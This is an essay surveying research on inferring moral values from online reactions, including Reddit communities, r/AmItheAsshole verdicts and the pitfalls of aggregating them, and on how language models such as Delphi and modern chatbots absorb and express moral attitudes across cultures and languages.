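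People judge what others feel from the posts they see, and they tend to overestimate outrage. In *Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks*, Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues (2023) messaged Twitter users within 15 minutes of a political tweet and asked how outraged and how happy they had felt while writing it. Other people then read the tweets and guessed how the writers had felt. Across three studies, readers overestimated the writers' outrage by about 0.6 points on a seven-point scale, but not their happiness. Readers who used social media more to follow politics overestimated outrage more, with a correlation of about 0.2.

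Some writers may have played down their anger when a university researcher asked about it, which would produce the same gap. General carelessness among the readers is an unlikely explanation, though, because the results differed for outrage and happiness. Carriere (2026), in *A comment on "Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks"*, found that a processing error had duplicated observations in the three studies, and got the same results after correcting it.

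Brady and colleagues then built two feeds from these tweets. Writers in both feeds had reported equal outrage, but one feed contained the tweets that readers misjudged most. Participants who saw that feed thought the whole network was more outraged. In a further experiment, they also thought it was more accepting of outrage and more politically extreme. Software trained to detect outrage may make the same mistake, because the people who label its training tweets are readers too.

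A small group can create much of this impression. Brady and colleagues cite evidence that a politically extreme minority produces most of the political content people see, which is possible because some users post far more than others. A moderate user who mistakes the feed for public opinion may then post more angrily to fit in, as people did in the simulated network. Her posts would make the mistaken impression look more accurate to other readers and to anyone counting angry posts.

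Her feelings might change as well. *Perceived Shared Condemnation Intensifies Punitive Moral Emotions* links the belief that others condemn an act to a stronger desire to see the offender punished. It also raises the possibility that a few early critics attract others until the punishment goes too far, as it arguably did with Justine Sacco.

### Whether the anger is real anyway

One defense of using online reaction totals as evidence of people's values is that platforms reveal attitudes more than they create them. The political scientists Alexander Bor and Michael Bang Petersen surveyed Americans and Danes and reported in 2022 that people who are hostile in political discussions online are mostly hostile offline too. They argue that online debate seems nastier largely because hostile people are more visible there.

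In *Digital Social Norm Enforcement*, Rost, Stahel and Frey (2016) analysed 532,197 comments on 1,612 online petitions and found that, during waves of outrage, people who gave their names were more aggressive than anonymous commenters. This suggests that online anger isn't mostly a pose that people would be unwilling to put their names to. But people who sign their comments can also get credit for them, and the difference was larger both where commenters had incentives of this sort and where they were motivated by the cause itself.

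The reply is fairly convincing about individuals. Someone who writes furious comments about hot cars probably does get furious about such things, and the small effect of likes on Twitter fits that view. The reply is much less convincing about how common such people are. If hostile people are just as hostile offline but more visible online, a count of visible posts will exaggerate their numbers, even if every post is sincere.

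### Separating a platform's effects from its users' feelings

The features of online reactions most likely to come from the platform are the share of anger, the intensity of the language, one comment's lead over another, and any sudden change after a redesign. The platform probably has less effect on whether people blame the dog's owner or the photographer, since likes and ranking seem more likely to intensify how people express their opinions than to reverse those opinions. Heavy moderation could still hide one side's comments.

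To test whether a site affects how people express anger, researchers could recruit people who use both Facebook and Reddit, show them the same photograph on each site at different times, and ask them privately how angry they are. Comparing totals from the two sites wouldn't be enough, because the sites attract different people. If the same people feel equally angry but write angrier comments on one site, the difference comes from the site or from their audience there. Varying the buttons and the ranking while keeping the audience the same would help separate the two effects.

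Researchers can also test a platform's influence by comparing comments before and after it changes its design. Suppose that after Facebook stopped rewarding angry reactions in September 2020, the share of angry comments there fell from 12% to 8%, while the share on a site that had changed nothing fell from 10% to 9%. The second site's drop suggests that the news had become a little calmer, so Facebook's change would account for about three of its four percentage points. This assumes that the two sites would otherwise have changed by the same amount, which researchers could check by comparing their trends in earlier months.

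Similar emotional reactions across platforms are good evidence of shared feelings only if the platforms differ in how they rank and reward posts. If several sites rank posts by engagement, they may all show the same excess of anger, and a researcher could mistake the effect of a common business model for a universal human response. Adding a chronological forum and a site without public like counts would make the comparison more informative, although a chronological feed is biased toward whoever posts most often.

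## What differs between online communities, and what averaging them hides

Reddit is divided into subreddits, which are forums that users create and moderate themselves, such as r/vegan and r/legaladvice. All subreddits have the same voting buttons, so the buttons can't explain why two subreddits upvote different comments. Comparing subreddits is a way to see how much values vary among people who use the same site and often the same language.

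### Ten values in 12,000 forums

*Investigating Human Values in Online Communities*, which found no match between countries' forums and national surveys, mainly aimed to compare subreddits with each other. It used Schwartz's ten basic values: power, achievement, hedonism, stimulation, self-direction, universalism, benevolence, tradition, conformity and security. Benevolence means care for the people one is close to, while universalism extends to all people and to nature. Conformity means holding back from acts that would upset others or break social expectations. Schwartz arranges the values in a circle, with compatible values next to each other and conflicting values on opposite sides.

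The researchers collected more than nine million posts and comments from 11,616 subreddits, written between January and August 2022. They kept only texts with at least ten words and ten upvotes, so the data reflect what each community approved of more than the full range of what its members wrote. One program estimated whether a text related to each value, and a second estimated whether the text was for or against that value, on a scale from −1 to 1. The researchers then averaged the results for each subreddit.

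On test data, the first program had an f-score of 0.76 and the second 0.72. Three people also ranked Reddit texts by how closely they related to a value. The program's rankings correlated with theirs at 0.51, while the people's rankings correlated with each other at 0.63. The program is therefore somewhat worse than people at this task, which people also find hard. Averaging over hundreds of texts removes many of its random errors, but a phrase it always misclassifies will distort the score of any subreddit where that phrase is common.

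The scores pick up real differences between communities. Pairs of subreddits that shared many members had more similar value profiles than random pairs, averaging 0.81 compared with 0.64 on a measure where 1 means identical profiles. Members of r/vegan and r/AbolishTheMonarchy wrote very negatively about conformity, which fits communities that want to change what most people around them do.

Opposed communities can also have similar value profiles. r/Feminism and r/MensRights disagree about a lot, but both strongly opposed conformity, and universalism, benevolence and self-direction came up often in both. Two groups can both appeal to fairness for everyone and still disagree about who is to blame for a divorce.

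A few results are hard to believe. For example, members of r/monarchism often discussed tradition, but the program rated their attitude to it as negative. They may have been complaining that traditions are dying out, and the program may have misclassified those complaints as hostility to tradition.

### What earns upvotes

In *Uncovering the Internet's Hidden Values* (2026), Goyal, Lambert and colleagues studied what communities reward. They took 16,000 comments from 80 popular subreddits, half from 2016 and half from 2022, all with scores in the top 5% for their subreddit. They gave the language model GPT-4o each comment and the one it replied to, and asked for up to three words describing what made the reply popular. After merging similar words, they had 64 values for 2016 and 72 for 2022, including a category for comments the model labeled as not deserving their upvotes. Two people checked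 a sample of the model's labels and accepted 77% of them.

Only humour and being relatable appeared in at least three quarters of the subreddits in both years. In 2022, r/legaladvice was the only subreddit with no popular jokes in its sample. Most values were local, with 49 of the 72 appearing in no more than a quarter of the subreddits. With just 100 comments per subreddit each year, some values were probably missing by chance. But rules explain some of the gaps. Personal stories earned upvotes in many subreddits but are off-topic under the rules of r/legaladvice.

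The two values that nearly every community rewarded make a comment enjoyable to read but have little to do with right and wrong. Communities agreed less about kindness. Goyal and colleagues rated comments for supportiveness, agreement and politeness, and tested whether kinder comments were more likely to get high scores. Among the subreddits with a statistically clear result, kinder comments did worse in 76% in 2016 and 82% in 2022. They did much better in a few, including r/aww, where people post cute animals.

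Upvotes probably don't amount to moral approval. In most of these communities, polite comments tend to get fewer upvotes, but voters more likely find polite agreement dull than disapprove of politeness. Some also upvote abuse. GPT-4o found nothing worth rewarding in 135 of the comments, most often because of offensive language, though each was in its community's top 5%. Part of that mismatch arises because GPT-4o's training makes it avoid praising controversial remarks.

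### Readers who see different values in the same post

Both Reddit studies used software to label the values a text expresses, which assumes that there is a right answer. In *Whose Values?*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) tested how much human readers agree. After a short training, 1,079 Americans each rated 30 posts from X. They scored how strongly each post expressed each of 19 values from a newer version of Schwartz's scheme, on a scale from 0 to 6. Each post typically had six readers.

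The average correlation between two readers' ratings of the same post was only 0.20, and between one reader's ratings and the average of the others' it was 0.26. Epstein and colleagues call this measure extremely conservative. If two readers each find one value in a post, but not the same one, their correlation is slightly negative, even though they agree that the other 17 values are absent. If neither finds any values, they agree completely, but that pair has to be left out of the calculation.

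A simpler measure also shows disagreement. On average, a reader's rating was 1.1 points away from the mean of the other readers' ratings. The gap was smallest for personal security, at 0.4 points, and largest for caring and humility, at 1.6. For example, everyone who read the post "Not all disabilities are visible!" thought it strongly expressed concern for all people, and nobody thought it expressed tradition. But they disagreed about humility. Only some took the post as a reminder to be humble about what one can know about other people.

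The disagreement came partly from consistent differences in how readers interpreted posts. When the researchers used each reader's answers to 25 calibration questions to adjust a language model's predictions, the correlation with that reader's ratings rose to 0.33, which couldn't have happened if people had been rating at random. For eight of the 19 values, including achievement and societal security, how much readers cared about the value helped predict whether they would see it in a post. Labels used to train software therefore partly reflect the labellers' own values. Comparing two subreddits with the same program is safer than trusting either score alone, because the labellers' habits affect both.

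### A forum that gives verdicts

Users of r/AmItheAsshole ask for moral judgments directly, whereas on most forums researchers have to infer them from tone or votes. According to *A history of the advice genre on Reddit*, the subreddit dates from 2013, when r/AskReddit kept rejecting its creators' question, and by 2022 it was the most-viewed community on the site. Nautilus puts its membership at 24 million. A user describes a conflict and asks who was in the wrong. Commenters reply with a code to blame the poster, the other party, everyone or no one, or to ask for more information.

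*Mapping Topics in 100,000 Real-Life Moral Dilemmas* (Nguyen, Lyall and colleagues, 2022) sorted posts into 47 topics. Communication and relationships were the most common, and most dilemmas combined at least two topics, such as family and money. *A large-scale investigation of everyday moral dilemmas* (Yudkin, Goodwin and colleagues, 2025) analysed 369,161 posts. In 44% of them, someone in a relationship had done, or wanted to do, something the other person disapproved of. Commenters were most likely to condemn dishonesty.

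Yudkin and colleagues also surveyed 510 people who matched the US population on census traits, and these respondents reported dilemmas similar to those on the forum. The forum therefore seems to cover Americans' everyday moral problems fairly well. But people can judge the same problems differently, so the survey doesn't show that the American public would reach the forum's verdicts.

The voting rule also makes a verdict less representative than it looks. Users vote comments up or down, and after 18 hours a bot labels the post with the judgment of the highest-scoring comment. If three commenters blame the poster and their comments score 700, 600 and 500, while a fourth clears her and scores 900, the bot labels the post in her favour, even though the comments against her have twice as many points in total. Voters on nearly every subreddit also reward humour, so the top comment may win partly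 because it is funny.

Speed also affects the verdict. Over five months in 2022 and 2023, the winning comment was written an average of 14.5 minutes after the post. *Influence of the majority group on individual judgments in online spontaneous conversations* (2025) notes that the bot calculates the verdict only once, so later judgments don't affect it. The label stays the same even if the poster adds an important fact the next day.

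The best information on who takes part comes from an August 2019 survey of more than 15,000 users, reported in VICE's *On Reddit's 'Am I the Asshole?' This Is Who Decides*.

| Trait | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Live in North America | over 68% |
| White | over 80% |
| Aged 18 to 34 | 77% |
| Aged 45 or over | 3.4% |
| Female | 63% |
| Left-wing, centre-left or far left | about 75% |
| Muslim | 1% |
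| Hindu | under 1% |
| Have never posted or commented | just over half |
| Comment frequently | 3.6% |

The respondents chose to take part and made up about 1.5% of subscribers, so the exact figures are unreliable. But the group is so unlike humanity as a whole that it would still be unrepresentative even if the figures were far off. On a questionnaire based on moral foundations theory, the respondents cared most about harm and fairness and least about purity, which is typical of people on the left.

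Commenters are also slightly kinder to people like themselves. Hou, Daumé and Rudinger (2026), in *Intergroup Bias Predicts Expressions of Social Judgment and Empathy*, studied 126,716 comments whose writers had revealed their age and gender in their own posts. Commenters were 3.2 percentage points more likely to clear a poster of their own gender than one of the other gender. The difference was 5.4 points when the other party in the conflict was of the other gender. Commenters were also more lenient toward people close to them in age.

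These effects are small compared with the 70% of comments that cleared the poster, but they don't cancel out, because women wrote 81% of the comments in this sample. These effects alone make the comments about two points more lenient toward female posters than male ones, and collecting more comments from the same people would not remove that gap.

A larger distortion probably comes from the stories themselves, since forum members almost always hear only one side. The psychologist Peter Ditto told VICE that observers who have the same information as the person who acted tend to think like that person. In the same five months of 2022 and 2023, 72% of verdicts cleared the poster and blamed the other party. This may be because people who worry about their behaviour mostly behave well, or because they choose which details to include.

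A verdict is thus decent evidence of what appeals to young, left-leaning, mostly North American readers who have heard one person's account, but poor evidence of what an older or more religious public would think, let alone people in other countries. The forum would probably side with a woman who married against her father's wishes, and the label on her post would not show that anyone disagreed. Yudkin and colleagues avoided this problem by calculating the weighted share of comments that condemned each poster and calling the post controversial if that share fell between one third and two thirds.

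### One figure for two groups

A threshold like theirs works better than the forum's label, but it can still fail when the people behind the count belong to groups that disagree. Suppose group A writes 80% of the posts about some act and group B writes 20%. In group A, 90% of posts condemn the act, and in group B, 10% do. The pooled share is

0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 10% = 74%

That share meets the two-thirds rule the Hokkaido program used, so the program would classify the act as bad. If the groups had equal weight, the share would be 50%, and the program would not classify the act either way.

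If A writes a share *w* of the posts, the pooled share that condemns the act is 10% + 80% × *w*, which exceeds two thirds only when A writes more than about 71% of the posts. If A's members lose interest in the subject and their share of the posts falls to 70%, the pooled share drops to 66%, below the two-thirds threshold, although nobody in either group has changed their mind.

The figure would also be 74% if 74% of each group condemned the act. The groups would then agree with each other, and the disagreement would be within them. For a yes-or-no question, the standard deviation cannot distinguish the two situations either, because it depends only on the pooled share. A researcher has to look at the groups separately.

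Averaging ratings hides division in a similar way. On a scale from −5 to +5, which the Hokkaido raters used, an act that everyone rates −1 has an average of −1, and so does an act that 60% of people rate −5 and 40% rate +5. The first act mildly bothers everybody, while most people find the second appalling and the rest admire it. A household robot that treated both as slightly bad would misjudge the second in every home, because nobody sees that act as slightly bad.

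### When 101 judges are worth less than they seem

The usual defence of counting judgments is Condorcet's jury theorem. If 101 independent judges are each right 60% of the time, their majority is right about 98% of the time. Small departures from the theorem's assumptions change this result considerably.

Copying makes the majority less reliable. Suppose 20 of the 101 people repeat the first person's judgment and the other 80 judge for themselves. If the first person is right, the majority almost certainly is too. If she is wrong, she and her followers cast 21 wrong votes, and at least 51 of the other 80 people must be right to outvote them, which happens only about 28% of the time. Overall, the majority is right about 71% of the time. With 40 copiers, it is right about 60% of the time, which is no better than the first person alone. On r/AmItheAsshole, readers can see earlier comments before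 they judge, and in experiments on a similar site, a single random upvote could start a lasting lead.

A shared bias can be worse than readers copying one another. If a poster doesn't mention that she had been drinking, and this omission gives each reader a 40% chance of being right, the majority of 101 independent readers will be right only about 2% of the time.

Groups A and B show what goes wrong when someone applies the theorem without checking its assumptions. Suppose 74 of 100 posts condemn the act and 26 acquit. Before reading them, we think the act is equally likely to be wrong or not, and we believe each writer judges independently and is right 60% of the time. Each vote to condemn then multiplies the odds that the act is wrong by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and each vote to acquit divides them by 1.5. The 48 extra votes to condemn give odds of 1.5⁴⁸, or about 280 million to one.

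But if A's members mostly learned their view from each other, and B's did too, then the 100 posts amount to something closer to two conflicting opinions, and the odds are back near one to one. Real groups fall somewhere in between, because some members do think for themselves, but we can't work out how many from the number of posts.

The theorem assumes that one answer is correct for everyone, but Prinz denies that this is true of morality. If he is right, A and B may each be correct by the standards of their own culture, and the size of the majority shows only which group posts more.

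### Alternatives to the single average

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by reporting results differently or using another rule, but each option removes only one of the hidden choices.

#### Reporting the spread

The simplest improvement is to publish each group's figure next to the pooled one. Researchers can also calculate how much of the disagreement lies between the groups. With votes scored 1 for condemning and 0 for not, the variance in the example is 0.74 × 0.26 = 0.192. The variance within each group is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The remaining 0.102, just over half of the total, comes from the difference between A and B. That share would be zero if 74% of each group had condemned the act.

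Someone still has to choose the groups. If dog owners react one way and everyone else another, a breakdown by country may not show the difference. *Investigating Human Values in Online Communities* treats each subreddit as a group, which its researchers acknowledge hides disagreement among the subreddit's members. Reporting the spread also doesn't settle what a machine should do when it has to act. A robot could ask its owner when reactions are divided, but the Hokkaido robot was meant for homes where the owner might be out.

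#### Giving groups equal weight

Giving each group equal weight stops the one that posts most from deciding every question. But the result depends on how people are divided into groups. In the example, if A consisted of three forums whose members hold the same view, counting each forum as a separate group would count that view three times instead of once.

| Way of counting | Share that condemns the act | Passes two thirds? |
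|---|---|---|
| Each post counts once | 74% | Yes |
| A and B count equally | 50% | No |
| A counts as two forums, B as one | 63% | No |
| A counts as three forums, B as one | 70% | Yes |

If every community counts equally, a group on Reddit could gain influence by splitting into several subreddits, since anyone can start one. Countries and religions are harder to multiply, but counting countries equally would give a person in Iceland several thousand times the influence of a person in India. That may be reasonable for finding out whether a value exists in every country, but it is much harder to defend as a way of deciding what everyone should do.

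#### Requiring agreement between groups that usually differ

A stricter rule accepts a verdict only when groups that normally disagree both support it. If the rule required two thirds of each group to condemn an act, the act in the example would fail, because only 10% of B condemns it. An act that 80% of A and 70% of B condemn would pass, even though the pooled figures for the two acts are similar (74% and 78%).

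X uses a version of this rule in Community Notes, which adds context to misleading posts. Its formula treats each rating of a note as the sum of four parts: an overall average, the rater's general leniency, the note's quality, and how well the note matches the rater's viewpoint. If a note is popular only with one side, the last part accounts for its good ratings. To appear publicly, a note generally needs a high quality score, which it can earn only if people with different viewpoints find it helpful.

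Looking for agreement between people who seldom agree is the best of the alternatives for finding shared values, because one group's habits can't easily explain such agreement. It is also harder to skew with a flood of posts from one side. But the result depends on which disagreements the designers consider. American Democrats and Republicans may agree on something that most Indonesians reject, and two rival groups may share a prejudice against a third.

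The rule also gives each group a veto. If it had required slaveholders and abolitionists to agree in 1850, it would have returned no verdict on slavery, and a machine that treats "no verdict" as permission would have allowed slavery. So the designers have to decide what the machine does when groups disagree, and that decision will determine the outcome on many of the most serious questions.

#### Modelling each community separately

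The last option gives up on a common verdict and learns what each community accepts. Gerard and Volkova (2026), in *Density-Guided Response Optimization*, do this without asking anyone to label examples. Their method represents every text as a point in a mathematical space where similar texts lie close together. To judge a possible reply *x*, it finds the 150 earlier conversations most like the current one and compares *x* with the *n* replies people gave in them:

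score(*x*) = log [ (1/*n*) × the sum of *K*(*x*, *x*ⱼ) over those replies ]

*K* is near 1 when two replies are almost the same and falls toward 0 as they differ more. A reply scores well if it resembles many of the replies in similar conversations.

Gerard and Volkova tested the score on pairs of replies from seven subreddits. The reply users had preferred got the higher score in 57% to 72% of pairs, depending on the subreddit, where guessing would give 50%. A model trained on human preferences got 65% to 80%. When they compared each reply with a random sample from the whole subreddit instead of with similar conversations, the score's accuracy fell to between 49% and 68%. So even within one community, pooling different situations loses information about what people want.

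They then used the scores to train language models for communities with no labelled data, including eating disorder support groups and Russian-language groups that document a conflict. Other language models, checked against human experts on a sample, compared the replies for relevance and how authentic they sounded. Replies from the new method won about three times in four against the untrained model, but only slightly more than half the time against a model trained on the same text in the ordinary way. The comparison did not test whether the replies gave good advice.

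A separate model for each community avoids averaging vegans with carnivores, but it doesn't settle what to do when a vegan and a carnivore share a kitchen, or which model to use for someone who belongs to both r/Feminism and a conservative church. This approach also has to treat some members' behaviour as the whole community's. Gerard and Volkova warn that moderators and active members heavily influence the record, while silent readers and people who have left contribute nothing to it. A coordinated group could also change what the model learns by voting together.

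### Whether a hateful community's norms count

Gerard and Volkova's method will reproduce harmful norms if a community accepts them. They say any correction has to come from outside, by filtering the data or adding safeguards later. They also say the method isn't suitable as a general way to align AI across a platform. The other rules have the same problem. With equal weights, a forum devoted to contempt for immigrants counts as much as one for bird-watchers. If the rule requires agreement, that forum can block a verdict against harassment.

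Whether to exclude such a forum depends on the purpose of the count. A researcher who wants to describe what humanity feels has to include the forum's members. Excluding them and then reporting that everyone condemns harassment would be circular, like Hume's dismissal of the people who admired fasting. If the purpose is to guide conduct, there are good reasons to exclude the forum's norms, but those reasons are moral judgments that don't come from the count.

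Platforms often determine which communities researchers can study. Goyal and colleagues started from a list of 100 subreddits, but some dropped out because Reddit had banned them. Their results therefore describe communities that Reddit allowed, and a study of a site with looser rules might find that users upvote different things.

One defensible way to judge a community's norm is by whom it burdens. When a chess forum forbids jokes, the rule restricts its own members, who can object or leave. But when a forum approves of harassing immigrants, most of the people harmed have no say in the forum's norms. A designer could let communities set norms for how members treat each other, but require wider agreement, including from the people affected, for norms about outsiders. This resembles Rawls's condition that everyone concerned should have a fair chance to state their side.

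The test works less well for a forum where people with eating disorders encourage each other to fast. The norm would seem to be the members' own business because they are the ones it harms, but their illness may affect what they approve of, and those who have recovered may no longer be there to object.

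## What language models learn from online text, and whose morality it resembles

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can be trained on text from both a bird-watching forum and a forum devoted to contempt for immigrants. The models pick up moral attitudes even though their builders, unlike the Hokkaido group, don't count emotions or assign moral scores to acts. Each stage of training can give more weight to some people's attitudes and less to others'.

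### How moral attitudes enter a model

A language model first learns to predict text. Given a passage, it assigns a probability to every possible next word. Training raises the probability of the word that actually came next by minimizing the sum of −log p(next word | preceding words) over the whole collection of text. Suppose the words "leaving a dog in a hot car is" appear 1,000 times, followed 900 times by "cruel" and 100 times by "fine". The predictions with the lowest sum are 90% for "cruel" and 10% for "fine". The model's predictions then match the balance of opinion in the text, even though nobody labeled the act as wrong.

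This is the balance among people who write, so anything that skews a count of posts also skews the model. But unlike a count, a model's predictions also depend on context. It will predict outrage after a page from a dog-rescue forum but may predict a joke after one from a dark-humour forum. At this stage a model has absorbed the attitudes of many communities, and the wording of a question affects which of them it expresses.

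Before this training begins, developers choose which text to use. For GPT-2, in 2019, OpenAI gathered web pages linked in Reddit posts with a score of at least three, so Reddit's voters helped choose the training text. For DCLM, a large 2024 collection of mostly English web text, researchers wanted clear, informative writing. They kept the pages that a classifier rated most similar to sample answers for training chatbots and popular posts from r/explainlikeimfive, where people explain things in simple terms. Furious comment threads and writing in dialect probably pass such a filter less often than calm explanations do.

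Finally, developers train the model on people's ratings. Raters compare two answers to the same question, and a second program learns to give each answer a score *r* that predicts their choices. In the usual formula, a rater prefers answer A to answer B with probability 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)). Training then makes high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. The best trade-off between score and penalty multiplies the original odds of giving A instead of B by e^((r_A − r_B)/β), where a smaller β means a weaker penalty.

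This can make a model give the majority's preferred answer almost every time. Suppose 74% of raters prefer an answer that condemns an act and 26% prefer one that excuses it, odds of 2.85 to one. If the model was equally likely to give either answer beforehand and β is 0.1, its odds of condemning the act become 2.85¹⁰, or about 35,000 to one. Actual training rarely reaches this theoretical result, and companies also train models to follow written rules. Still, a chatbot's answer reflects both the opinions in the filtered text and what the raters and the company wanted it to say, so it isn't a direct measure of online sentiment.

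### From word associations to Delphi

Researchers were looking for morality in language software before chatbots became popular. TU Darmstadt's *Developing a moral compass from human texts* (2019) describes the Moral Choice Machine, which a team there built on a program that had processed a large body of text. The program placed questions such as "Should I kill people?" and the answers "Yes, I should" and "No, I should not" in a mathematical space, much as Xie and colleagues did with single words. The team scored each question by how much closer it was to "yes" than to "no", then added up the scores for several wordings.

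By this measure, one should not kill people but may kill time, the phrase Rzepka and Araki expected a crude word-counting program to get wrong. One should toast bread rather than a hamster. But earlier researchers had used the same kind of space to show that programs linked African American men's names with unpleasantness, and women's names with art more than technology. The score can't separate a moral norm from a prejudice, because both are associations in the text. TU Darmstadt also compared the method to a microscope for studying the values in a collection of texts, which describes it better than "moral compass" does.

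Delphi, a system from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington, learned from explicit moral judgments instead. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues trained an existing language model on 1.7 million judgments by crowdworkers, people who do small tasks online for pay (*Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, *Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2025). Delphi labels killing a bear wrong, killing a bear to save a child okay, and killing a bear to please a child wrong. On new examples, it matched the crowdworkers' labels 92.8% of the time, compared with 79.5% for GPT-4 without any sample answers. But the test examples came from the same collection as the training examples, so the score measures how well Delphi predicts the judgments of that kind of rater.

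Jiang and colleagues give two reasons for training a machine on many people's moral judgments instead of on rules. Abstract rules are hard for a machine to apply when they conflict, as "don't lie" and "don't hurt your loved ones" do when the truth would hurt. Researchers who write rules also have to rely heavily on their own values, and using a large collection of other people's judgments reduces that reliance. Jiang and colleagues trace the idea to a 1951 paper in which Rawls proposed finding the patterns in people's judgments of particular cases. They also cite evidence that philosophical intuitions are surprisingly stable across demographic groups.

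In a 2022 critique of Delphi, Zeerak Talat and colleagues objected that a system like this presents some people's judgments as ethics. Delphi answers "it's wrong", but its data can only support the claim that certain American crowdworkers would probably call it wrong. Takeshita and Rzepka (2025) cite this critique in *JETHICS* when warning about their dataset of Japanese moral judgments. They point out that even if a whole society's agreement made an act right, only three or four people checked each of their examples.

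Jiang and colleagues accept much of this. They say that Delphi predicts judgments without endorsing them, that its raters were mainly educated, white Americans, and that it isn't ready to guide anyone's decisions. But their second argument is incomplete, because choosing whom to ask is also a value judgment. Rawls wanted judgments from people who were informed, calm and impartial, and nobody screened the crowdworkers for these qualities.

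The researchers relied on their own values when they tried to correct Delphi's prejudices. They assumed that everyone has the rights in the United Nations' Universal Declaration of Human Rights, rather than deriving this from the crowdworkers' opinions. They combined 38 of those rights with 213 groups of people, producing 8,094 statements such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi rejected 1.3% of them overall, and 6.1% of those about groups such as poor and homeless people. When the team changed the wording to say that people *should* have the right, Delphi rejected only 0.2%. It may have learned the difference between how the world treats poor people and how people think it should. To reduce the errors, the team collected new judgments on questions that users had put to a public demo, many of them about race and gender, which lowered the overall rejection rate for the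 original statements from 1.3% to 0.7%.

Delphi also got only some customs right. It labeled greeting someone with a kiss on the cheek normal in France and rude in Vietnam, but it labeled eating with the left hand normal in India, where many people find it offensive.

### What models know about national opinion

*Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models* (Mohammadi, Papadopoulou and colleagues, 2025) later compared about 20 general-purpose models with two international surveys. In the World Values Survey, people in 55 countries rated how justifiable 19 kinds of behaviour are. The other, a Pew survey, covered eight moral topics in 39 countries. For most of the models, the researchers compared the probabilities of sentences such as "In Egypt, divorce is always justifiable" and "In Egypt, divorce is never justifiable". They did the same with four other pairs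 of terms, such as *right* and *wrong*, and averaged the differences. They asked OpenAI's chat models directly for a number, so those results aren't strictly comparable with the rest. The table shows how some of the models' scores correlated with the surveys.

| Model | World Values Survey | Pew |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4o | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.47 | 0.68 |
| Gemma 2 (9 billion parameters) | 0.44 | 0.57 |
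| Falcon (40 billion) | 0.39 | 0.67 |
| Llama 3.3 (70 billion) | 0.04 | −0.04 |
| Llama 2 (70 billion) | −0.33 | −0.60 |

Size alone doesn't explain the results, since both Llama models are much larger than Gemma. Each correlation covers all countries and topics together, so a model that gave every country the same scores could still correlate fairly well with the survey by rating stealing lower than divorce. The survey figures are also flawed. Mohammadi and colleagues replaced "don't know" and missing answers with zero on a scale from 1 to 10, so a country looks stricter when more of its people decline to answer.

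Some of the same researchers found that small, older models understate moral differences between countries (Mohammadi, Meijer and colleagues, 2025, *Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?*). Moral scores had a variance of 0.075 in the World Values Survey, but only 0.004 to 0.021 in the five models, which included two versions of GPT-2. None of the five had more than 0.8 billion parameters, so this is weak evidence about current models.

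Researchers have to ask a model for its own moral judgments to find out whose morality it applies. A prompt that names Egypt tests only whether the model can accurately describe what Egyptians think, which an anthropologist could do without sharing their views. *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?* (Powdthavee, 2026) summarizes earlier studies in which models expressed values resembling those of English-speaking, Protestant European societies. The models also overestimated how much Western populations care about moral matters and underestimated how much other populations do.

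### The same dilemma in another language

If a model has absorbed the attitudes of many communities, asking in Hindi might bring out Indian attitudes and asking in Arabic might bring out Arab ones. Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested this in six languages in *One Model, Many Morals*. The paper's latest version covers 13 downloadable models, including Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 from 2026. One of the datasets, UniMoral, contains separate judgments from people in each language, so a model could score well in Hindi without agreeing with Americans. The models' average f-scores were 0.75 in English, 0.63 in Spanish, 0.62 in Chinese, 0.57 in Russian, 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi.

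This ranking could reflect weak language skills rather than an English-language morality. Guessing between two possible answers would score about 0.5, so a score of 0.32 in Hindi suggests that the models often misread the questions or failed to give a usable answer. A model that applied American values in Hindi would still match Indian raters wherever Indians and Americans agree. On another dataset, of Chinese people's judgments, the models did best in Russian (0.51), with Chinese, English and Spanish close behind. Asking in Russian is unlikely to bring out Chinese morality, so small differences between languages probably have little to do with culture.

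The models' explanations are better evidence of a Western tilt. Farid and colleagues used another model, Llama 3.3, to classify Qwen3.5's explanations by ethical theory. Utilitarian reasoning about consequences was the most common kind in every language except Hindi, where reasoning about duties was. Appeals to God's commands made up no more than 3% of explanations in any language, including Arabic. An expert who checked 40 of the explanations, in English and Hindi, largely agreed with Llama's classifications. But a model's stated reasons may not be what produced its answer, and dilemmas where both options have drawbacks encourage people to weigh consequences too.

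The team also had data on the moral values of the people who judged the UniMoral dilemmas, from a questionnaire based on moral foundations theory. If the models had taken on each community's values, those values should have helped predict the models' choices, but they rarely did. How much the human judges cared about preventing harm did not predict the models' choices in any of the six languages.

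To see where moral answers come from, Farid and colleagues searched the training text of OLMo 2, a model whose training data is public. Only about 3% of the words in its English answers were in passages that exactly matched the training text. More than 90% of the matching documents came from DCLM, a filtered collection of web pages. Answers in other languages mostly matched pages in the same language, although English pages dominated the ten most frequent sources for Arabic and Hindi answers. The low overlap means the model wasn't simply copying posts, but it could still have been paraphrasing them. Farid and colleagues caution that a match doesn't show that a document caused an answer.

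Powdthavee explored a specific reason why moral answers might differ by language. Where officials routinely demand bribes, people may learn to see paying them as a way of coping, and their language may reflect that experience. Powdthavee gave six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3, dilemmas in Danish, Japanese, English, Chinese, Swahili, Hindi, Thai, Indonesian and Bengali. The models rated how acceptable each act was from 1 to 5.

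The dilemmas in the first of the two experiments explicitly mentioned the institutional problem, such as whether it is acceptable to make an informal payment to an official to get a permit. The models' 48,128 ratings differed no more between languages on these dilemmas than on private ones about friends and family. The question's language explained less than 0.2% of the variation in the ratings.

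The second experiment, which Powdthavee reported in May 2026, added versions that left the state of the institutions unclear. The languages differed more on these versions than on private dilemmas (p = 0.007), but not clearly more than when the problem was explicit (p = 0.086). Powdthavee had preregistered the
 second comparison as the main test. Each ambiguous dilemma also had only one translation per language, while the others had two, so quirks of wording averaged out less and could have made the languages look further apart.

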